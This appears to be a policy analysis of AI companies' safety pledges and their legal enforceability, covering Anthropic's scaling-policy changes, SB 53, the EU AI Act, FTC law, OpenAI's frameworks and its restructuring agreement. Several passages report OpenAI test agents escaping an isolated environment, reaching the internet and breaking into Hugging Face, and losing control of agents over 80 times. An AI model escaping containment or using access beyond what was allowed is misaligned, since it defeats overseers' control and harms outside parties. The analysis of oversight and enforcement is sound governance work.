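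Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. The most important change came with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic would pause if a model reached a dangerous capability and the company could not put adequate safeguards in place, though it could use temporary measures to reduce the risk while it finished the required ones. Version 3.0 no longer commits Anthropic to pause regardless of what competitors do.

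Anthropic's commitments to delay models now depend on its lead over rivals. In the latest version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says it will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

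### Was Anthropic right to drop the pledge?

Anthropic says it made the change because the danger to society depends on every developer. It argues that if one paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It acknowledges that the situation it fears had not yet arisen.

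This argument depends on what rivals would do after a pause. If they carried on at the same speed, Anthropic might achieve little by pausing and lose its influence. But a pause by a leading developer could also persuade governments that the danger was real, or make it easier for another company to stop. Anthropic can't know which would happen, and it has a commercial interest in believing that rivals would carry on.

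*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cautiously defends the revision. GovAI argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. A government that relied on a false promise to pause might delay its own preparations for the danger. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. FLI's finding about the four leading developers is consistent with that worry but does not show that Anthropic influenced the others.

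Critics reply that the new policy constrains very little. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic now has almost no meaningful commitments about when to release a model, since it promises to make a strong argument and judges for itself whether the argument is strong. FLI's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic restore the earlier pledge.

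The timing supports the critics, because Anthropic revised the policy two weeks after admitting that it had become hard to rule out that its newest model could automate AI research. A promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is expensive, and if a company can withdraw the promise as that moment approaches, outsiders should never have relied on it much. GovAI's point about honesty is still good, but it supports the revision only if Anthropic would have broken the old promise. If Anthropic would have kept it, the revision gave up a valuable commitment.

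The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, which included no exception for competition. Anthropic could answer that it explained the change publicly, as the Seoul text requires, and that it has not yet had to choose between keeping the promise and proceeding with a model. But being allowed to change its approach to a goal does not obviously allow it to give up the goal.

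### Has Anthropic met its roadmap dates?

In exchange, version 3.0 introduced something that most developers' pledges lack, a public list of safety goals with dates. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments" but goals against which it will openly grade itself. The company keeps an archive of old goals and a log of every change. The table follows seven items that had come due or finished early by late November 2026, according to that log and to Anthropic's *Previous goals*:

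| Goal | Original date | Outcome, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Begin ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Reported on 2 April that it had begun two |
| Write an internal report on data retention and misuse | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Set a further goal on data retention, or announce that it would not | 11 May 2026 | Announced on 5 May that it would not |
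| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, with costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Check training and behaviour systematically against Claude's constitution, its published principles for the model | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired on 19 October |
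| Build an internal method that finds weaknesses in its safeguards better than outside bug hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic therefore met five of these seven roughly on time. In July it also said it had met an eighth goal, a roadmap for policymakers, with a policy document called the Advanced AI Framework. Ten days before the secure research environment was due, the company postponed it, saying it wanted to put the staff and money into more urgent security work. That may have been the right decision, but a tracker that kept the original date, as the US medicines regulator usually does, would still record the work as 138 days late.

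Anthropic most clearly fell short on its goal for Claude's constitution. It had promised to test its safety arguments thoroughly, partly by checking whether its methods could detect models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. In October it said it had done this less extensively than intended, but did not explain why. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed. That is a reasonable ground for dropping a check, but training data will change, and a clean sample today is little evidence about next year's data.

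Anthropic had already loosened part of that goal in July. It originally said it would update the public constitution within 90 days of changing the version it used internally. Under the new wording, the 90 days begin only when it deploys a model trained on the changed version. Anthropic described this as a clarification, but the public could now wait much longer to learn of a change.

Anthropic's best-supported success is its search for weaknesses in its safeguards. It compared an automated system with human bug hunters on eight questions across three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the human contest. These details make the claim much easier to assess than the statement that a project "broadly" succeeded. But Anthropic designed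 and judged the comparison, and said in October that a fuller account was still to come.

Some of the goals would have been easy to meet. Anthropic could meet its goal on further data retention plans either by setting a new goal or by announcing that it would not set one. Similarly, it has pledged to publish a policy proposal on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 or explain why it did not. Pledges like these at least require the company to say something by a known date, but they don't require it to do anything else.

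Outside checks on the roadmap are limited. Anthropic shares the full version with its staff, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, but removes sensitive details from the public version. About once a year, it will pay an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but not whether the results were good.

Outsiders can check some of the remaining pledges much more easily than others. Anthropic promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on giving independent evaluators deeper access to AI companies, and anyone will be able to see whether it appears. The company also aims, by 1 January 2027, to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour. If it says it has succeeded, the public will have to take its word unless it lets an outsider inspect the records.

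## When can an AI developer's own pledge be enforced in law?

A government can enforce a developer's safety pledge if a law requires the company to follow it, or if the company misled the public about whether it was keeping it. California has both options. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large AI developer breaks its own published safety framework. In November it used older laws to sue OpenAI, partly over safety assurances that the state calls misleading.

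No government appears to have fined an AI developer for breaking a safety pledge yet. The closest test of SB 53 so far is a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI broke its own framework when it released GPT-6 Astra. Part of that complaint is well supported by the framework's text. But the risk of fines also gives companies a reason to write vaguer promises.

### California's SB 53

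SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks. Because of the words "comply with", a developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law.

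Only California's attorney general, currently Rob Bonta, can sue for the penalty. He would have to prove what the framework required and that the company did not do it, but not that anyone was harmed or that the company meant to deceive. In this respect a framework resembles an Australian enforceable undertaking. But the developer writes the framework alone and can change it, provided it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

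The law separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception does not excuse a company for failing to follow the framework.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have set up a regulatory regime for the largest models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). The governor vetoed it. SB 53 is less demanding because it lists the subjects a framework must cover but leaves most of the rules to the developer.

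The law does not require an outside audit either, so the attorney general depends on what companies publish, on incident reports and on people who come forward. The law protects employees who report risks and gives the public a way to report serious incidents, as the law firm Metaverse Law notes. An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company skipped a promised test.

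### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's law, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but with two state laws in force, one state can investigate when the other chooses not to. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology news site, lists Illinois' SB 315 among other state bills filling the gap left by Congress.

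The federal government could remove these legal protections. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, and it proposed no federal duty to publish a framework or let anyone verify it. If Congress agreed, developers' frameworks could again become public pledges with no specific law behind them. A company deciding whether to keep an expensive promise due in 2028 has to consider whether SB 53 will still apply then.

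### What signing the EU's Code of Practice changes

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, secure them and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in much more detail how to do this. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

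A signatory can point to its compliance with the Code as evidence that it meets the Act. A company that hasn't signed has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

Breaking the Code is not in itself an offence. To fine a signatory, the European Commission must show that the company intentionally or negligently broke the AI Act, although a company that ignored the Code would have lost its easiest defence. The Commission's position is stronger in competition law, where a broken commitment is enough for a fine. When it sets a fine under the AI Act, the Commission must take into account the company's commitments under the Code.

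The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluations of models and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. However, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

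The AI Act also includes a version of the competition-law commitment. If the Commission raises a serious risk with a developer and the developer offers specific measures, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. It does not appear to have used this power yet, but doing so could give a dated safety promise far more force than a signature on the Code.

### When is a broken promise a deception?

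Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so customers can't sue under it.

A false claim about current practice is easier to prove than a deceptive pledge about the future. If a developer tells its customers, "We monitor every agent during testing," when it has switched the monitor off, the statement is false, and an investigator can prove this from the company's records. If it says, "We aim to monitor every agent by next June," and the monitor isn't ready by then, the statement may still have been true when the company made it. The FTC would need evidence that the company never intended to do the work, or had no reasonable basis for thinking it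 could. An internal email cancelling the project a week before the announcement would help the FTC's case, but a late project with a real budget and staff would not.

Deferred commitments are therefore hard to enforce as deceptions, especially when the company qualifies them with words like "aim" and "expect". The company becomes easier to pursue if the deadline passes and it claims to have done what it promised, because that is a statement about the present.

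The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception under section 5. Instead, it obtains an order, and breaking that order can bring a fine of more than $50,000 per violation. In 2012 Facebook accepted such an order, which made its privacy promise binding, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for breaking the order.

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. The FTC had not announced a case against OpenAI or Anthropic.

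### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

States have their own laws against deception, and the most advanced case was brought under California's. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

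In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but in fact "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Most of these alleged assurances were about the company's practices at the time, so the state avoids much of the difficulty of proving a false promise about the future.

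The suit makes two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show fraud under that law, the state has to prove that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive it. The second claim, which doesn't depend on a promise, is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a whole community.

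California wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalize each defendant $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

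The total penalty, at $2,500 per violation, depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But courts can also count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

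OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

California did not bring either claim directly under SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws. Bonta may have preferred the older law because it lets a judge order OpenAI to change its testing, while the main sanction in SB 53 is a capped penalty. The table compares the routes:

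| Route | Who can act | What they must prove | Main penalty | Use over AI safety pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | The developer broke its framework or made a misleading statement about it | Up to $1 million per violation | No known case |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | A breach of the Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | In force from 1 January 2027 |
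| EU AI Act | European Commission | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No known fine |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | FTC | A statement that was likely to mislead and mattered to consumers | An order, then more than $50,000 per violation of it | Investigation confirmed |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Mainly public prosecutors, and people who lost money | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | Court-ordered changes, repayment, and $2,500 per violation in suits by prosecutors | Lawsuit against OpenAI |

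### Did OpenAI break its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex?

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards was also the Midas Project's first allegation under SB 53. The watchdog relied on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In the model's safety report, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards" for a "High" rating in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The safeguards the Midas Project found missing are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

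OpenAI argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company pointed to a clarification in the same safety report, which required these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The timing is awkward because OpenAI published the clarification with the release it was meant to justify. If a developer could decide what its framework means at each release, the duty to comply would constrain it very little. SB 53 lets a company change its framework openly, so OpenAI could have amended the sentence and explained why.

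A court might still side with OpenAI, because judges are reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule. However, they also often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project. Nobody has tested which principle would apply to a rule that the defendant wrote for itself.

OpenAI has other possible defences. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" threshold and classified it as "High" as a precaution. The state would also have to show that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow the Preparedness Framework, since OpenAI did not publish the framework it now names to comply with SB 53 until May.

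### Did it break its framework with GPT-6 Astra?

The later complaint concerns that newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. In it, OpenAI identifies four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for most of these dangers.

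Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had not assigned a tier in any category to its major releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no loss-of-control category. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times.

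OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with the law. But OpenAI states in the newer document that this "is our Frontier AI Framework" under California's act, which means that OpenAI itself chose which promises it could be fined for breaking.

The allegation is weakest for harmful manipulation. OpenAI wrote that it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess this danger. It has not published any tiers for it, so it can hardly have broken the framework by leaving one out.

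For cyberattacks, the omission may be little more than a missing label. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, whose definition of "Critical" closely matches Tier 3 in the newer document, so a reader with both documents could work out the tier.

The serious part of the complaint is the alleged lack of a loss-of-control assessment. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates "the severity and probability of harm" from this risk. It also called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, which leaves it free to change their definitions but doesn't explain why an assessment would be missing altogether. The omission matters more because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment two months before Astra's release.

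OpenAI's best defence is the exact wording of its pledge. It promised to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable", to document the results of its risk assessments and to publish details of them when it launches a model, but it never explicitly promised to publish a tier. Fortune reported that OpenAI had committed to give each model a tier in every category and to take set measures at each tier, which is a firmer commitment than the text contains.

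Even so, OpenAI may have broken the law. If it never assessed Astra for loss of control, it probably failed to follow its framework. If it did the assessment but didn't publish the result, it may have broken a separate duty in SB 53 to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. Outsiders can't tell which happened, but the attorney general could demand the documents.

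The possible penalty is modest, at most $3 million for three releases at $1 million each. If a court treated each category as a separate violation, the maximum for the 12 violations would be $12 million, or $9 million if harmful manipulation is excluded. The law also ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a missing label would probably bring a much smaller penalty than a missing assessment.

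Bonta does not appear to have publicly accepted or rejected either of the Midas Project's complaints. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI around the start of October, but it concerned cybersecurity incidents. The office also said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

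### OpenAI's two frameworks

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one. The texts support this on several points but not on all of them:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
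| Dangers with defined levels | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control |
| A model at the most dangerous level | Stop further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy if the remaining risk is unacceptable; no express rule to stop development |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will work with third parties if it judges that a release warrants it | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
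| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Covered "in some cases" |
| Who judges the danger | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, has defined responsibilities | The same group advises, with fewer defined responsibilities |

OpenAI's newer framework covers much smaller disasters than its voluntary policy does. It also adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, two risks that developers are expected to consider under the EU's Code of Practice. The law therefore seems to have made OpenAI write about dangers for which its voluntary policy had no thresholds.

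The biggest loss in OpenAI's newer framework is the rule on stopping development. OpenAI may approve a model for continued development when it considers the remaining risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, OpenAI says it won't deploy the model, but doesn't say what happens to its development. This matters because a model can cause harm before its release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

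The critics' point about outside testing is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI could have avoided outside tests under either document. The phrase "may solicit" commits OpenAI to nothing, but the promise to involve third parties in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already depended on whether the company thought a release needed it and whether suitable testing was available.

Some of OpenAI's firmest promises in the newer framework are procedural. It will publish material changes within 30 days and assess the framework at least once every 12 months from the date SB 53 took effect, so the first assessment is due around 1 January 2027. OpenAI also promised an annual review in the Preparedness Framework. By September 2026 it had not updated that document for 17 months, according to Not For Private Gain. This doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped the review, since a review need not lead to changes.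 But if it misses the January assessment under the newer framework, California can seek a penalty.

A line on security could matter more. OpenAI wrote that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that it runs models in isolation and limits their outside connections. Two months later, its agents reached the internet from a test environment. OpenAI could answer that it did isolate the agents but they broke out, and that "by default" allows exceptions. Still, the line is a specific statement about current practice in the document that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow, so a prosecutor could compare it with the company's records.

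The two documents are also harder to separate than OpenAI's labels suggest. In the newer one, OpenAI states that they "together describe" its practices and refers readers to the older one, the Preparedness Framework, for details of how it governs releases. A prosecutor could argue that this makes at least some of the framework binding too. OpenAI would reply that it mentioned the framework without promising to follow it.

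### Do enforceable promises become narrower?

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also published a separate document for the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework, alongside its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher says the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant because its terms are so easy to meet.

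OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep its Preparedness Framework separate from its newer framework for legal compliance. It uses the Preparedness Framework partly to develop the science of managing severe risks, and wants room to try new methods. If every experimental idea could lead to a $1 million penalty, its lawyers would remove most of them. California and the EU also use their own definitions, which don't match the categories OpenAI chose. OpenAI (2026) explained that the newer framework was for "specific regulatory obligations", while the older one covered practices that go beyond the law.

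Legal duties need precise wording because a company should be able to tell in advance what will get it fined. That is a good reason to have two documents, but it does not explain phrases such as "may solicit" and "where appropriate and practicable", which are no more precise than the wording they replaced. A precise promise, which OpenAI could follow exactly and an inspector could check, would be that an outside laboratory will test every model above Tier 2 before release.

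SB 53 does little to prevent vague drafting, because it penalises a company for breaking its framework but mostly not for writing a weak one. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, has defended this restraint, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to write the best standards into law. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules but objects to leaving them to the companies. She points to American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. A similar body for AI could update its tests every few months without a new law, but it would need experts who don't depend on the developers for their next job.

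The law can still apply to a promise that a company moves into a voluntary document. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers what a company says about managing catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. California's lawsuit already uses OpenAI's alleged failure to follow internal policies as evidence that it misled the public. If OpenAI tells customers that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its safety work and then stops following it without saying so, the state could sue over that assurance. The state would probably have more to prove, though, than if the same promise were in the document OpenAI wrote for SB 53.

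## What has OpenAI's agreement with California and Delaware secured in its first year?

OpenAI met the firmest deadline in its agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware seven weeks early. In September 2026 its nonprofit gained a second director who does not also sit on the board of the business. The nonprofit's safety committee can still halt releases, and its chair has testified that the committee twice formally asked for delays. OpenAI's first annual public report was probably due by 28 October 2026, but there is no confirmation that it has appeared. Outsiders can't check most of the other promises, which concern private meetings, unpublished contracts and directors' reasons for their decisions.

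The agreement is a closer precedent for AI safety pledges than the Canadian privacy case because several of its terms deal directly with dangerous models. Its main weakness is that it sets no penalty for a broken promise.

### Why OpenAI needed the attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) benefits all of humanity. By late 2024 it wanted to end the nonprofit's control over its business and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues both profit and a stated public purpose.

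Charity law allowed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to object to OpenAI's recapitalization. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means everyone. California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state. An objection from either could have led to a court case and left investors unsure what they owned.

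Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. After she and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The two officials spent several more months negotiating the details. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October. The next day, Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

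The officials had the most leverage before 28 October, while OpenAI still needed their consent. Reversing the deal has since become much harder. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors who bought into the new structure.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan but a downgrade from the structure the company had used since 2019. The original plan would have made the nonprofit a minority shareholder with no say over safety. Under the older structure, the nonprofit managed the whole business and its mission came before profit in every decision. The mission now comes first only in decisions about safety and security. The safety committee existed before the deal, so the attorneys general largely preserved powers it already had.

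### What did OpenAI promise?

The first 21 of the California memorandum's 28 paragraphs mostly set out what OpenAI will do. The table sorts the most important promises into standing duties (which apply all the time), dated duties, and duties to inform.

| Kind of duty | Promise | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | It has no duty to use this power |
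| Standing | On safety and security, the business's directors consider only the mission, not investors' returns | No full definition of "safety and security" |
| Standing | Most of the business's directors are independent | The business's own board decides who is independent |
| Standing | The business gives the nonprofit staff, research access and other resources free of charge | Only what the nonprofit reasonably requires |
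| Dated | Within one year, a second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | No required expertise |
| Dated | The business reports publicly on its progress toward the mission at least annually | No required contents and no date for the first report |
| Inform | Senior executives are available to meet the attorney general quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year | No public record of the meetings |
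| Inform | The nonprofit gives 21 days' written notice before consenting to any of four listed changes | The attorney general gets notice but no veto |

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. The business must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. But OpenAI promised only that the committee would have this power. If the committee approved a dangerous model after a careless review, OpenAI would not have broken that promise, although the committee's members might have breached their duties to the nonprofit.

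The rule on considering only the mission is unusually strict, because directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its purpose against shareholders' interests. It covers everything the safety committee does, but its limits are unclear because the committee's authority comes from a board document of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain expresses regret that the rule does not explicitly cover other subjects on which profit and the mission could conflict, such as lobbying.

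The nonprofit controls the business through a special class of shares, called Class N. While it holds them, only it can appoint the business's directors. Under the company's certificate of incorporation, both the nonprofit and the other shareholders can remove directors, but the other shareholders need a two-thirds vote and can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit's board may choose to give up the Class N shares.

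The 21-day notice applies to a change of control, a change to the business's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares and a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposed change at the nonprofit's expense, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. These terms usefully protect the company's structure, but none of the four changes involves an AI model, so OpenAI has no express duty to warn the state before a risky release or to report an accident promptly.

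The nearest substitute is a general promise to supply "timely information about its operations" for the regular meetings. California's experience since then suggests this may not be enough. In its November 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

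Some promises are also weaker than the officials' announcements suggest. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Bonta announced "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". The memorandum makes that commitment subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' legal duties, so the directors could move the company if they decided those duties required it.

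Delaware's terms are nearly the same as California's. Not For Private Gain's later assessment matches 18 of 20 California promises to a paragraph in Delaware's statement. The other two concern headquarters and charitable assets in California. The wording differs on the OpenAI Charter, a set of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. California's text requires the business to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the business "will use", while Delaware's announcement more directly lists using those principles as a commitment. Neither document sets out how OpenAI would decide that a rival was close enough.

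### Can the attorneys general enforce it?

The memorandum has several features of a binding contract. OpenAI and the attorney general "agreed" to its terms, and their representatives confirmed that they had authority to bind their respective sides. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement has no expiry date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent, so OpenAI cannot rewrite these promises on its own, though it can rewrite its safety frameworks that way.

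However, the text does not specify what happens if OpenAI misses one. There is no fine, no period for correcting a failure and no list of orders the court should make. Paragraph 22 contains the only express conditions on the attorney general's promise not to object:

- nothing material changes at OpenAI that would require it to update the information it supplied;
- OpenAI has not left out facts material to the review;
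- the nonprofit's board approves the restructuring.

These conditions mainly protect Bonta's October 2025 decision. None of them clearly covers a report that is late a year after that decision.

On one reading, the attorney general can sue on the memorandum as a contract and ask a judge to order OpenAI to keep its promises. This works best for duties with deadlines, since a judge can easily see whether a report exists. It works less well for the rule that directors consider only the mission, because the state would need evidence of why they made a decision.

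Another problem is that the memorandum names only the nonprofit and the attorney general as parties, but the business is supposed to publish the annual report. A court could perhaps order the nonprofit to use its control of the business to get the report published, but the business might reply that it never promised the state anything itself.

On a more drastic reading, a broken promise frees the attorney general to challenge the restructuring. Bonta agreed not to object "in reliance on" OpenAI's statements, and he reserved all his rights in paragraph 28. This argument would be much stronger if OpenAI had misled him about its plans in 2025 than if it had meant to keep a promise and later failed. A judge would be very unlikely to undo a deal of this size over a late report.

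The attorneys general can also rely on ordinary charity law, under which the nonprofit's directors owe duties to its mission and to the public, however the memorandum is interpreted. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if directors failed to remove colleagues who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. The promises would help show what the directors knew they were supposed to do. But courts tend to give directors considerable discretion, so proving a breach could take years.

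No court appears to have tested any of these readings. The contract reading fits the duties with set dates best, and charity law seems better suited to a serious failure by the safety committee. The likely result under either is a court order, which deters less than the fines the European Commission can impose for a broken commitment.

The memorandum did not protect OpenAI from other claims. In November, California sued both the nonprofit and the business in the court that the memorandum names for disputes, but neither of the state's claims is for breach of the memorandum. That may be because unfair competition law carries financial penalties and the memorandum does not.

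### Has OpenAI met the dated promises?

On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board. He and Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, are the only two of the foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the business's board.

California's wording leaves a small doubt about whether this was enough. It calls for "at least one current" director of the nonprofit, besides Kolter, to serve only on that board. If "current" means directors as of October 2025, a newcomer does not count, and one of the existing directors should have left the business's board. Christiano counts if it means directors at the end of the year. Delaware's announcement calls only for two directors who are not on the business's board. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment that critics published for the agreement's first anniversary,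 accepts that his appointment met the requirement.

Those critics suggest the appointment was a public relations move, because it came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety. The approaching deadline explains the timing at least as well. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain had also asked for a new director with expertise relevant to overseeing safety, and his background fits that request. The critics' stronger complaint is that nine people still owe duties to both the nonprofit and the business.

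The annual report is harder to assess. OpenAI had not published one by early September, according to Not For Private Gain, and whether it has done so since is unconfirmed. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but does not say when the first year starts. The natural reading is that the first report was due within a year of the restructuring, but OpenAI could argue that it may wait until the year ends and then take some time to write the report.

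The report only has to "demonstrate" progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could easily fill it with descriptions of charitable grants and useful products. Not For Private Gain calls for it to cover eight subjects, including when the safety committee has used its powers, what resources it has and how it learned of safety incidents. Those details would make the report much more useful to the public, but OpenAI did not promise to include them.

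### Has the safety committee used its power?

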